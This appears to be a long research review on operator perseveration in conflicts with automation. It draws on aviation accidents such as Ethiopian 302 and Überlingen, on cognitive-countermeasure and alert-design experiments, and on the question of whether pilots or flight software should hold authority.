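All 157 people on board Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 died. The crew used the recommended cutout switches 38 seconds after MCAS first acted, rather than simply continuing to fight the trim. But the switches left the stabilizer fixed in a nose-down position, and for the next two and a half minutes the crew had to hold the nose up with an average force of 94 pounds.

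The crew needed the hand wheel to get out of this position. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* gives the investigators' estimate that they would have had to turn it 40 times, against a force of 42 to 53 pounds. FlightGlobal reported that in simulations with the accident's trim setting, pilots could not move the wheel above 220 knots, and the aircraft was flying at 340. In a test on Boeing's equipment, pilots at 340 knots could turn the wheel with two hands but not with one, according to a passage of the interim report quoted in the forum post *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*. That test used a trim error of 1.5 units instead of 2.5 because the equipment could not reproduce the larger error.

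The procedure was therefore close to unworkable by the time the crew reached that step, though it might have worked earlier. The US directive noted that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before switching the trim off, and the captain had only partly done so. Switching the electric trim back on was risky, but it was a reasonable response to a wheel that would not turn. In doing so, the crew tried another method instead of persisting with the one that was failing.

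Investigators disagreed about how much the crew contributed to the crash. Ethiopian investigators gave the probable cause as repetitive, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS due to an erroneous sensor reading, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, the US and French agencies accepted the role of MCAS but identified pilot error as a critical contributing factor. They also disputed the Ethiopian view that the sensor probably failed because of a production defect. The French agency thought a foreign object, most likely a bird, had struck it.

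The criticisms in the French BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* mostly concern the period before MCAS activated. When the stick shaker activates, pilots are supposed to disconnect the autopilot and the autothrottle, the system that sets engine power. The captain tried to engage the autopilot three times in about half a minute and left the autothrottle on. The BEA suggests that the first attempt may have been a symptom of growing stress. It also faults the captain for using too little electric trim against MCAS and for not reducing thrust when the aircraft went too fast.

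The crew's third attempt to engage the autopilot succeeded, and it flew the aircraft for 32 seconds, so the repeated attempts may not have been perseveration, although they resemble it. The fourth attempt, near the end of the flight, could also have been justified because MCAS could not operate with the autopilot on, though nothing in the recording shows that the crew had this in mind.

The crew's handling of the thrust is a better example. The engines stayed near takeoff power, and the overspeed warning sounded for the last two minutes and 23 seconds. Both pilots mentioned the speed, but neither reduced power. Higher speed made the column and the wheel harder to move, so slowing down would have helped with both problems. Like the doctors who treated Elaine Bromiley, the crew tried several methods to achieve one aim, getting the nose up, and left the other problem alone. That fits stuck-in-set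 perseveration, but it is also possible that both pilots were pulling so hard that they had no hand or attention to spare. The BEA says that the physical effort probably reduced their capacity to think. They may also have had a reason to leave the power alone, since reducing thrust on a 737 tends to lower the nose.

It is unclear whether better use of the electric trim could have saved the crew at the end. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* states that the crew eventually could not oppose MCAS with either the column or the electric trim. But at about 330 knots, nine seconds of electric trim had stopped and reversed the second MCAS activation. At about 370 knots, the crew made only two short inputs, so the recording does not show whether a longer one would have worked.

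### Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. A controller in Zurich was handling the area alone from two workstations while a colleague rested. The controller noticed late that the aircraft were converging and told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly.

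Both aircraft carried TCAS, a traffic collision avoidance system. When two such systems detect that their aircraft may collide, they coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Seven seconds after the controller spoke, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb and the Boeing's crew received one to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend and kept following the controller's instruction. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

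The controller on the ground did not know that the instruction to descend conflicted with TCAS, because TCAS did not report its instructions to controllers. The Tupolev's crew knew of the conflict, and one pilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb. Another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend and told them that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock position, ahead and to the right, when it was actually on their left.

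Climbing would probably have prevented the collision. But the crew had one instruction to climb, from a machine, and two to descend, from a person who appeared to see the whole situation. They could not see that descending was failing, the way a pilot can see that an aircraft is not leveling off. If the Boeing had stayed level, the same descent might have saved them.

German investigators named both the controller's late action and the crew's decision to descend against the TCAS instruction as immediate causes. They also found that the international and company rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew therefore had no clear rule for choosing between the controller and TCAS, and they had about half a minute to decide. Perseveration adds little to that explanation. The crew stayed with the first instruction they received, but trusting a controller was normal practice,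 so their persistence does not show that they were unable to change their minds.

### What accident reports can establish

Flight recorders give a good record of what the controls did and when. The Ethiopian data show that the crew found the cutout switches, and the Japanese data show that the autopilots were off for almost all of the last minute before the crash at Nagoya.

The Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorder did not record MCAS activations or the position of the cutout switches. Investigators inferred both from other data. For example, when the computer ordered a trim movement and the stabilizer did not move, they inferred that the switches were in the cutout position. The recorder also logged the pilots' electric trim commands only while the switches were in their normal position. If the captain had kept pressing the disabled trim switch, which would be a clear case of perseveration,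 the data would not show it. The final report also gives two figures for the maximum force on the column during the last dive, 110 pounds in its summary and 180 pounds in its flight history.

A crew's thinking is much harder to establish. At Nagoya, neither pilot clearly announced an intention to use the autopilots, so we don't know what the pilot who engaged them expected them to do. In the Ethiopian case, the BEA concluded that the crew probably never saw the messages warning that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The recorder did not store those messages, so investigators used calculations and a simulator to establish that they had appeared. The BEA's conclusion depends on the pilots never having mentioned them. In the 2012 robot experiment, by contrast, the researchers could use eye-tracking data and debriefings to check what participants had noticed.

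Published reports may also omit evidence that the investigators had. The BEA complained that the published transcript left out passages showing the Ethiopian first officer's difficulties, and it had to publish its final comments separately because the Ethiopian report linked to a different document. The BEA described the first officer as overwhelmed and not proactive, yet the published part of the transcript shows him twice suggesting the cutout switches. Agencies with access to the same recordings drew different conclusions about the crew, which shows how much judgment goes into identifying a cause. Under international rules, investigators work to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame, so they list every factor worth fixing and seldom estimate how much each one mattered.

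The greatest obstacle to using these reports as evidence about conflict in general is that they leave out nearly every crew who landed safely. In *GHOST*, Dehais and colleagues rely on such reports, both civilian and military, to call conflict a major cause of air accidents. The evening flight from Denpasar is a rare exception, included only because the same aircraft crashed the next morning. If mechanics had fixed the sensor overnight, the main public record of a crew overcoming MCAS would have been a log entry about mismatched instrument readings.

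## Interrupting perseveration by changing the display

The operators who persisted in the 2012 robot experiment had missed three alerts on their screen. Designers usually respond to a missed alarm by making it louder or brighter, or by adding another. But operators who are too absorbed to take in alarms may miss the new one too.

The Toulouse group uses a cognitive countermeasure, which briefly removes the information an operator is fixated on and replaces it with a message about the real problem. *The perseveration syndrome in the pilot's activity* describes Ghost, a research program Airbus ran on the idea.

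### Why remove information

Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, base the countermeasure on a theory of attention that Posner and Dehaene published in 1994. The theory divides attention among three brain networks. One keeps a person alert, one handles planning and decisions, and one, the orienting network, moves attention from place to place. Moving attention takes three steps, which for the robot operators would be:

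1. Disengage: stop attending to the video.
2. Shift: move attention to another part of the screen.
3. Re-engage: settle on the new information, such as the battery icon, and take it in.

An icon that turns orange gives operators something to re-engage with, but they must first pull their attention away from the video themselves. Blanking the video does this for them, because there is nothing left to watch. If the message then appears where the video was, they hardly have to shift their attention.

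The researchers also suggest that the brain has to filter out everything else to concentrate on the video, and that removing the video may release this filter. This is conjecture, because they did not record brain activity. The theory also addresses only narrowed attention, which is one of the possible reasons for persisting.

### Pilots above a fogbound airfield

Dehais and colleagues first tested countermeasures in December 2002, on pilots with between five and 3,500 hours of flying experience. In the main test, 19 pilots had to fly a simulator from Toulouse-Blagnac airport past three radio beacons and land at Francazal. In one version of the flight, they could not see the airfield until it was too late to land. In the other, the runway was visible from a distance but disappeared into thick fog as they approached. In both versions, the right decision was to return to Blagnac.

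The researchers expected pilots to fixate on the horizontal situation indicator, the instrument that shows the route and any deviation from it. An experimenter at another computer could turn it black for a few seconds. Two short messages then appeared in its place, warning that landing was dangerous and telling the pilot to look at the central display. That display showed a report of low visibility at Francazal and an instruction to fly back to Blagnac.

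| | Without countermeasure | With countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 7 | 12 |
| Returned to Blagnac | 0 | 9 |
| Landed by luck through a gap in the fog | 3 | 1 |
| Crashed | 4 | 2 |
| Circuits of the airfield before crashing or landing | 1 (five pilots) or 3 (two pilots) | |
| Circuits before the countermeasure | | 2 (nine pilots), 3 (two pilots) or 5 (one pilot) |

The difference in how many turned back is unlikely to be due to chance. An exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.003 (author's calculation).

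The last two rows of the table, however, give reason for caution. Five of the seven pilots without the countermeasure had crashed or landed after a single circuit, whereas everyone in the other group completed at least two before the experimenter intervened. The groups were therefore behaving differently before the countermeasure appeared. The researchers do not explain how they assigned pilots to the groups, and the experimenter could change the weather from the same computer. A pilot who has circled twice has also had longer to see that the fog is not lifting, and may be more willing to leave. Among pilots who flew at least two circuits, neither of the two without the countermeasure turned back, while nine of the 12 with it did (p-value about 0.11, author's calculation).

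The pilots who turned back said that the countermeasure had changed their minds immediately and that briefly losing the display had not caused them stress. Four military pilots found the suggested solutions close to what a human copilot would have proposed. It is therefore unclear whether a voice giving the same advice would have worked as well without blanking the display.

Two of the three failures involved the pilots who said they had flown badly on purpose to test the simulator. The third is more worrying because the pilot circled five times before the experimenter intervened, became more and more stressed, and afterwards reported noticing no countermeasure at all. This pilot was the kind of operator the countermeasure was meant for, and the case shows that an operator can miss a countermeasure just as they can miss an alarm. Dehais and colleagues conclude that perseveration becomes harder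 to break the longer it lasts, which is plausible but rests on one person.

### The wording of the message

The first version of the message said "Don't land". Pilots ignored it because they thought it was a bug in the simulator. When the researchers changed it to "Fly back to Blagnac" or "Immediate overshoot" (an instruction to break off the landing), pilots understood and obeyed at once. The paper doesn't report how many pilots saw each version, so we cannot estimate the size of the effect.

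A pilot who reads "Don't land" doesn't learn what is wrong or where to go. The better messages give an action the pilot can start immediately, such as flying to Blagnac. But they also make the experiment harder to interpret, because a pilot can follow the instruction without having become more flexible.

The experimenter used a milder technique for smaller mistakes. Nine pilots selected a wrong radio frequency, flew at the wrong altitude, or forgot to retract the flaps or landing gear. The experimenter blinked the display each pilot was looking at and showed the error there, for example that the gear was still down. All nine corrected it at once. They preferred this to a conventional alarm because they could see immediately what the problem was. There was no comparison group, and pilots can fix a forgotten landing gear without giving up a goal, so this is better evidence about how to design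 alerts than about how to break perseveration.

Two other pilots flew a different scenario in which the left engine failed. One received no countermeasure, did not notice the failure, and hit the ground. The other received a message about the failure and the direction of a nearby airfield, and landed there.

### The robot trial

The 2011 trial used the ground robot and the low-battery event of the 2012 experiment. Dehais and colleagues report that they randomly assigned 23 staff from two aerospace institutes to a control group of 12 and a countermeasure group of 11. Both groups had the same training and saw the same alerts when the battery ran low. For the countermeasure group, the screen also went through these steps, starting at the moment of the failure:

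1. The video disappeared for one second.
2. An explanation of the robot's behavior took its place for three seconds.
3. The video returned, with the explanation superimposed on it for three more seconds.
4. The explanation disappeared, and the screen went back to normal.

The robot stood still until the sequence ended.

| During the low-battery stage | Control group | Countermeasure group |
|---|---|---|
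| Noticed the battery failure | 4 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Let the robot return to base | 4 of 12 | 10 of 11 |
| Heart rate above rest, beats per minute | 11.48 | 1.55 |
| Time spent looking at the video | 91.13% | 60.05% |
| Areas of the display looked at | 4.66 | 7.81 |
| Change in gaze switching rate since the previous stage | −32% | +328% |

An exact test on the decisions gives a p-value of about 0.009 (author's calculation). The researchers excluded a twelfth member of the countermeasure group because of eye-tracker problems. Even if that person had kept control of the robot, the p-value would be about 0.036 (author's calculation).

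In 2012, Tessier and Dehais gave a slightly different account of what appears to be the same trial. They reported that nine of the 11 participants let the robot go and two persisted, and that the message replaced the video for four seconds. With nine of 11, the p-value is again about 0.036 (author's calculation), which still supports the conclusion, but less strongly. They also call the countermeasure test a "second experiment", carried out after the one with 13 people, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment of 23 people to two groups.

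The control group may not be new evidence either, because it may overlap heavily with the 2012 sample. Eight of the 12 controls persisted and four gave way, while in the 2012 experiment nine of 13 persisted and four gave way. Both experiments used the same robot, and staff from one institute worked on both. If the samples do overlap, the 2012 experiment does not independently confirm the behavior of the 2011 controls.

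The gaze and heart-rate results add less evidence than their size suggests, because people who had let the robot go no longer had to steer, as in the 2012 experiment. The countermeasure group looked at about as many areas as the four people who gave way in 2012 without a countermeasure, so giving way, rather than the countermeasure itself, may explain the wide scan.

### Which part of the countermeasure worked

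The robot trial is good evidence that the countermeasure as a whole helped. It is much weaker evidence that removing information helped, because the countermeasure group also received a clear explanation in the middle of the screen, while the control group had only the ordinary alerts. A conventional message superimposed on the video might have worked just as well.

Stopping the robot may also have helped. For seven seconds the robot was not rolling away, and the countermeasure group had no reason to fight it for control. A designer could build in such a pause without hiding any information.

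The timing matters even more for conclusions about perseveration, because the countermeasure began at the same moment as the failure, before anyone could have repeated a failing action. It therefore prevented perseveration rather than interrupting it. The pilots in the 2003 test had been circling for some time when the experimenter stepped in, so that test comes closer to the group's claim, although its comparison is less sound.

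One result bears on removing the video by itself. During the first second, when the video had gone and the message had not yet appeared, nine of the 11 participants moved their eyes to another area. Five looked at the battery gauge, three at the mission stage and one at the map, so eight looked straight at something that would explain the robot's behavior. Blanking a display can therefore get people to look elsewhere within a second. However, the researchers give no matching figure for the controls, and the battery icon also turned orange at that moment, which could have attracted people's eyes once the video was gone.

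Operators can look elsewhere and still not change their plan. The pilots who dismissed "Don't land" as a bug saw the message and carried on. They needed a useful explanation as well as an interruption to the display.

### People who understand and continue

The one participant who persisted in the 2011 account had noticed the failure and understood the robot's behavior, but believed that the battery would last and kept trying to identify the target for 50 seconds, until the experiment ended. Tessier and Dehais report much the same of their two persisting participants. The instructions were to let the robot go immediately, so persisting was disobedience, but it may not have been a failure to think of alternatives. The message gave the cause of the robot's behavior but not the remaining battery time. If an operator wrongly guesses that a minute is left, displaying the remaining time would correct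 the guess better than blanking the video a second time.

Dehais and colleagues see this participant as a limit of the method, and compare the case with two pilots from 2003 who, they write, consciously continued to land although they knew the danger. But the 2003 paper says that those two were testing the simulator. People who crash a simulated aircraft out of curiosity tell us little about pilots who accept a real risk. (The 2011 paper also puts the 2003 group at 13 pilots, where the original results for the landing scenarios list 12.)

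If an operator has understood the problem and chosen to continue, repeating the countermeasure is likely to annoy them and may hide something they need. To avoid this, the software would have to distinguish this operator from one who has not noticed the problem. It cannot do so from the control inputs alone, because both operators keep hold of the joystick.

### The risk of hiding something the operator needs

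The robot could wait while its operator read a message, but an aircraft cannot. The robot operators had no video for four seconds, and an airliner approaching at 140 knots would cover about 290 meters in that time (author's calculation). A pilot may also be staring at one instrument because the aircraft is close to the ground and that instrument is the right one to watch.

Dehais and colleagues accept this. They regard countermeasures as a last resort for when ordinary alerts have failed and safety is at stake, as with an imminent collision, badly managed fuel or landing gear in the wrong position. They also want formal methods used to establish that the situation calls for one. They see head-up displays, which project flight information onto a transparent screen in the pilot's forward view, as a promising place to start. Pilots are prone to fixate on these displays, and briefly removing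 the information should be less dangerous because it is also available on other instruments.

They also suggest that when several alarms sound at once, the system could silence the less important ones until the operator has dealt with the urgent problem. Silencing alarms carries a similar risk. In one of Pizziol and colleagues' simulated conflicts, an overspeed alarm prevented the pilots from hearing that the autopilot had disconnected.

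### Alerts that hide less

Later experiments in air traffic control tested whether an alert can get a person's attention with less disruption. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* (Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2014) compared five alert designs. Most of the 30 participants were engineers who knew air traffic control well, and five were controllers. Each participant guided an aircraft along a route on a large radar screen and clicked on alerts that appeared beside other aircraft, well away from where they were working. They saw each design eight times.

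| Design | What appeared on the screen | Alerts missed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Static orange-red text | 20 |
| Colour-Blink | Blinking text | 21 |
| Box-Animation | Text with four yellow chevrons pulsing around the aircraft's label | 0 |
| Halo | Circles closing in on the aircraft, starting from the one being guided | 0 |
| Shadow-Mask | Everything else darkens, and the aircraft with the alert vibrates | 0 |

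French controllers were already using the first two designs, and they used the blinking one for possible collisions. Shadow-Mask is the closest to a cognitive countermeasure, but it dims the other information instead of removing it. The screen stayed dimmed until the participant responded or 20 seconds passed.

Nobody missed a Shadow-Mask alert, but participants guided their own aircraft less accurately with it than with either text design or the chevrons. They called it extremely intrusive, found it hard to resume what they had been doing, and wondered how they would manage two alerts at once. Halo also made them worse at guiding their aircraft. Participants responded slightly more slowly to the chevrons than to these two designs, but they missed none of the chevron alerts, and the chevrons caused no measurable harm.

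This weakens the case for taking information away, at least for people who are busy rather than perseverating. A moving yellow box was enough to get their attention. But these participants knew alerts would come, had instructions to answer them even before finishing an entry in the guiding task, and received 40 in about 20 minutes. An operator in a real emergency may be seeing their first such alert in years. Imbert and colleagues would still use masking, but only for the gravest emergencies, such as an imminent crash, and would make sure controllers rarely see it.

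In *Red Alert*, Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020) tested a method that changed the display even less. When an alert appeared, an orange-red tint flashed over the whole screen for 0.3 seconds. It was only 15 percent opaque, so controllers could read everything through it. Twenty-two experienced controllers worked through two demanding 15-minute scenarios, one with the flash and one without, in random order. Each scenario contained six collision alerts. The researchers did not tell the controllers about the flash, because they wanted to know whether people would understand it without training.

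With the flash, controllers detected 69.4 percent of the alerts, compared with 57.9 percent without it, and responded in 6.4 seconds instead of 9.7. The flash did not measurably worsen their guiding of aircraft or their workload ratings. On average, each controller caught about 0.7 more of the six alerts (author's calculation), which is a modest improvement.

The average combines two groups with very different results. Half of the controllers said afterwards that they had understood what the flash was for, and they detected 91.7 percent of the alerts in that scenario. The other half had seen the flash but took it for a software or screen fault, or for a trick to increase their stress. They detected 47.0 percent, and the flash did not help them.

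Saint-Lot and colleagues sensibly conclude that controllers need training, but training might not bring everyone up to 91.7 percent. The researchers grouped people by what they said at the end. Someone who happened to spot an alert just after a flash had a chance to learn the connection, so detecting alerts may have led to understanding as well as the reverse. The controllers who understood were also faster overall, counting both scenarios, so they may have been better at the task anyway.

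The controllers who thought the screen was faulty made the same mistake as the pilots who took "Don't land" for a bug. Many operators interpret an unexplained change in a display as a malfunction. In a conflict with automation, the operator may already suspect that the machine has failed, so a screen that goes blank without explanation could strengthen the false belief that is making them persist.

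The researchers also worry that people will get used to the flash if it comes too often. Their suggestions include varying its appearance slightly each time and using eye tracking so that the system intervenes only when someone's attention has failed.

### Deciding when to intervene

None of these experiments required a system to decide when to intervene. In 2003, software detected conflicts by the group's definition, but a person decided when to trigger the countermeasure and chose its content. In 2011, the experimenters caused the failure and sent the countermeasure with it. Without an experimenter, a system would have to detect both that something is wrong and that the operator has missed it.

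For the second part, Tessier and Dehais describe software that estimates attentional tunneling from five measurements:

- the percentage of time spent looking at the video
- the number of areas looked at in a set period
- the number of moves between areas in that period
- heart rate
- the variability of heart rate

The software calculates a focus score from the gaze measurements and a stress score from the heart measurements, then combines the two into a score for tunneling. It uses fuzzy rules, which work with degrees, such as "fairly focused", instead of yes or no. The result is an alert level of green, yellow or red.

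Tessier and Dehais show the output for two participants in the robot experiment. One persisted without understanding the conflict, and the alert level rose to red and stayed there. The other understood the conflict, and the level had fallen back to green about ten seconds after it ended. They find that both results agree with what the participants did.

But in both cases the level had already turned red before the battery failed, while the participant was steering by hand to identify the target. There was no failure to notice yet, and the task required watching the video. If the software had controlled the countermeasure, it could have blanked the video for both participants while they were doing the task correctly. The second participant's level fell only after they gave up control, so the software may have been detecting manual steering rather than tunneling.

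False alarms of this kind would be common even with a much better detector, because dangerous tunneling is rare. The proportion of alerts that are correct is:

correct alerts = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the proportion of checks made while an operator is dangerously tunneled, s is the chance that the detector recognizes tunneling, and f is the chance that it reports tunneling when there is none. Suppose that s is 90 percent and f is 10 percent. If operators are tunneled in one check out of 100, only about 8 percent of the alerts will be correct. If the system checks only after a battery failure, and two thirds of operators miss the failure, as in the 2011 control group, about 95 percent of the alerts will be correct (author's calculation, with invented values for s and f).

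A countermeasure should depend on evidence of a real hazard as well as on where the operator is looking. The system could then use the eye tracker for a narrower check, such as whether the operator has looked at the battery gauge in the ten seconds since it changed. This check would still miss an operator who looks at the gauge without taking in the reading.

A system that works this way needs a map of the display. Regis, Dehais and colleagues (2012) tried to do without one in *Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling*, so that the same detector could work on any machine. Their program labels each moment of the recording as a blink, a saccade or one of three kinds of fixation. It treats fixations shorter than 240 milliseconds as involuntary, meaning too brief for a person to process much, and those longer than 320 milliseconds as voluntary. It labels those in between as undetermined.

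They applied it to recordings from the 2011 robot trial. During the battery failure, the control group's eyes moved more slowly than the countermeasure group's, and the groups also differed in the time they spent in involuntary and undetermined fixations. Time spent in saccades did not differ significantly, which surprised the researchers because saccades are the fastest eye movements. The researchers infer that the countermeasure group made larger saccades rather than more of them.

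Regis and colleagues present these differences as a way to recognize tunneling, but they compared people who received a countermeasure with people who did not. A third of the control group noticed the failure and let the robot go, yet the researchers grouped them with the people who tunneled. Most of the countermeasure group had also stopped steering. To show that the method detects tunneling, the researchers would need to distinguish people who missed the alerts from people who noticed them while both groups were still driving.

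Heart rate is even less suitable. Dehais and colleagues point out that this is partly because changes in it are hard to detect over the short periods in which a system would have to act. Eye tracking at least shows where the operator is looking, and therefore which display to interrupt.

States other than tunneling can also narrow a person's gaze, as Stasch and Mack's 2025 experiment on stable and flexible focus showed. In their autopilot study of May 2026, Ficarella and colleagues tried to separate two others, disengagement after a long wait and the loss of vigilance over a session. They analyzed the four seconds before each change the autopilot made, when nothing on the screen prompted people to look anywhere in particular. Fixations, saccades, blinks and eyelid opening together distinguished the two states on average.

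A supervisor who has disengaged needs different help from one whose attention has tunneled. The disengaged supervisor may only need a reason to look at the task again, and blanking the display would take away what little they are monitoring. Ficarella and colleagues did not test a countermeasure. Their predictions of slow responses were only slightly better than guessing, so a system that used those predictions to decide when to hide a display would often be wrong.

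## Designing who has authority and how disagreements are shown

A countermeasure can alert operators to what they have missed, but designers still have to decide who controls the machine when the operator and the automation disagree. They can always let the operator prevail, let the automation prevail within set limits, or shift authority between them as the situation changes. Airliner manufacturers have disagreed for decades about how to divide authority in flight-envelope protection, which keeps an aircraft within safe speeds, angles and loads.

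### Hard and soft limits

On an airliner with fly-by-wire controls, computers read the pilot's inputs and send electrical signals to the control surfaces, so software can reduce or block an input. *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm* (Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues, 2016) describes the different limits that Airbus and Boeing set. Airbus uses hard limits, which pilots cannot exceed while the system is working normally. Boeing uses soft limits, which resist the pilot's input but which pilots can override with enough force.

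| Quantity | Airbus hard limit |
|---|---|
| Load factor (lift divided by weight), flaps and gear retracted | −1 to 2.5 g |
| Pitch | 15° nose-down to 30° nose-up |
| Bank | 67° |
| Angle of attack | A fixed maximum for each flap setting |
| Speed | Near the maximum, the computers raise the nose and the pilot cannot override them |

The best argument for letting the pilot override the automation is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. Aviation Today (1999) quoted Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who ran aircraft evaluation for the US Air Line Pilots Association. Rogers agreed that a load above 3.8 g might damage an aircraft, but said its structure is "more severely compromised by terrain impact." With soft limits, a pilot about to hit a mountain gets warnings and heavier controls, but can still pull 5 g.

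This argument applies only at fairly high speeds. Lift increases with the square of speed, so the highest load factor a wing can produce before it stalls is:

n = (V / Vs)²

Here V is the aircraft's speed and Vs is its stall speed in level flight. At 1.3 times the stall speed, the wing stalls at 1.69 g, well below the Airbus limit of 2.5 g. The aircraft must fly at 1.58 times its stall speed to reach 2.5 g, and at 2.24 times to reach 5 g (author's calculation). A pilot who pulls hard at low speed near the ground therefore needs stall protection more than permission to exceed 2.5 g.

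The best argument for hard limits is that the pilot can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the most lift the wing can safely give, without having to judge where the stall begins. With soft limits, a pilot has to make that judgment while frightened, and one who keeps pulling can force the aircraft past the limit.

Airbus (2023) reports that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89 percent for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. Airbus has an interest in this result, and newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways. Airbus also counts Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the aircraft with envelope protection, so the figure doesn't show that hard limits are safer than soft ones.

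Hard limits also depend on good data. According to Airbus, the protections keep working after any single system failure, but multiple failures can disable some or all of them. Lombaerts and colleagues explain that in a backup mode called alternate law, the aircraft loses its angle-of-attack and bank protections and keeps only the load-factor limit. The pilot then regains authority when the instruments may be unreliable, as they were on Air France 447.

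Flight computers that accept false data can override a crew that is flying correctly. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the official Australian investigation, describes how this happened to an Airbus A330 operating as Qantas flight 72 on October 7, 2008. The flight computers compared angle-of-attack readings from three units. If one of the two main readings differed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. One unit was producing brief false spikes, and the computers could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. At 37,000 feet, they pushed the nose down for less than two seconds, throwing almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured. The computers pushed the nose down again, less severely, nearly three minutes later.

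Airbus redesigned the software. The ATSB knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Investigators have no comparable count of the stalls the protection has prevented, so its benefits are hard to weigh against this rare failure.

Computers with the power to correct a pilot can also move the controls when nobody wants them to, and corrupted data remain a concern. In one incident, an A320 pitched down without a command and briefly lost altitude. The autopilot stayed on throughout, so this was not a dispute over a pilot's input. Airbus (2025) then announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and asked airlines to install software or hardware protection. EASA (2026), the European regulator, warned that an uncommanded elevator movement could, in the worst case, exceed the aircraft's structural limits. The FAA's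 *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) contains a US emergency directive for the same family of aircraft.

### Comparing the cost of each mistake

Designers can choose whether the person or the automation should prevail by multiplying the probability of each kind of mistake by the severity of its consequences. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* applies this method to detecting faults. The full calculation requires the rates of missed failures and false alarms for both the person and the automation, the probability that a failure has occurred, and the good and bad consequences of each decision.

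A simpler version with invented numbers is enough for a disagreement over control. Suppose the automation is right in 90 percent of its disagreements with the operator. Wrongly overriding the operator causes a loss of 10, wrongly deferring to the operator causes a loss of 1, and a correct decision causes no loss.

- If the automation always prevails, the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0.
- If the operator always prevails, the expected loss is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

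The operator should therefore keep authority, even though the operator is wrong in nine out of ten disagreements. With these costs, the automation should have authority only if it is right in more than 10 out of 11 disagreements, or about 91 percent.

The probability in this calculation must be how often the automation is right when it and the operator disagree, not how often it is right overall. Suppose there are two possible actions, and the automation chooses correctly in 99 percent of situations and the operator in 98 percent. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in about 3 percent of situations, and the automation will be right in only 67 percent of those cases (author's calculation). Automation that is 99 percent reliable overall could therefore fall far short of the 91 percent required.

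Perseveration changes the answer because it makes the operator's mistakes more expensive. The loss of 1 assumes that an operator who is wrong soon notices and lets go. An operator who keeps fighting until the battery is flat might cause a loss of 3. If s is the proportion of mistaken operators who persevere, the expected loss when the operator prevails becomes:

0.9 × (1 + 2s)

This is greater than 1.0 once s exceeds about 6 percent. With these numbers, even a modest tendency to persevere justifies giving the automation authority.

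Designers can also try to change the operator's mind before taking control away. Suppose that after a clear message, 80 percent of mistaken operators let go and the other 20 percent persist. Of the operators who were correct, 5 percent also give way because of the message, and each of these errors does as much harm as a wrongful override.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
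| Automation prevails | 0.1 × 10 | 1.0 |
| Operator prevails and nobody perseveres | 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 |
| Operator prevails and half of those who are wrong persevere | 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) | 1.8 |
| Operator prevails after a clear message | 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 10 | 0.59 |

The message gives the best result here, and would still be better than an override unless it misled more than 46 percent of the operators who were right (author's calculation). It works only if the operator has time to read it. A pilot two seconds from a stall cannot weigh an explanation, so hard limits make more sense for stalls than for a robot with a low battery.

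### How Boeing changed MCAS

Designers can also make a wrongful override less likely or less costly. Boeing did both when it redesigned MCAS, the software that repeatedly pushed the nose down in the two 737 MAX crashes. It made three main changes:

- MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and doesn't act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more.
- It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
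- It cannot trim the nose down so far that the pilots can no longer hold it up with the control column.

The sensor comparison makes MCAS less likely to activate when it shouldn't. The replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was miscalibrated by 21 degrees, and the two readings on the Ethiopian aircraft differed by almost 60 degrees, so this check would probably have kept MCAS from activating on either flight. Limiting MCAS to a single activation ends the cycle in which the pilots and the software repeatedly reversed each other's stabilizer trim. The limit on trim makes a wrongful override less dangerous, because the crew can still control the aircraft.

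With these changes, a crew should still be able to fly the aircraft even if they never work out what MCAS is doing. The original design relied on pilots to recognize an unfamiliar problem and disconnect the trim while a stall warning shook the column and the aircraft was close to the ground.

The disadvantage is that the aircraft loses the function when the sensors disagree. With only two sensors, the computers can detect that one is wrong but not which one. A third sensor usually lets them reject the faulty reading, though the Qantas flight had three and its computers still acted on false data.

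### Authority that changes with the situation

In adaptive automation, the system takes on more or less of the work as conditions change, for example when the operator is overloaded or performing badly. This is meant to help operators when they need it and keep them involved the rest of the time. In *Adaptive Automation*, a research review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. Limited research also suggested that it helped operators recognize and recover from automation failures.

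One way to vary authority is to blend the two agents' commands. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the usual formula for a car:

command to the car = λ × driver's input + (1 − λ) × automation's input

When λ is 1 the driver has full control, and when it is 0 the automation does. λ can be fixed or change with the driver's state.

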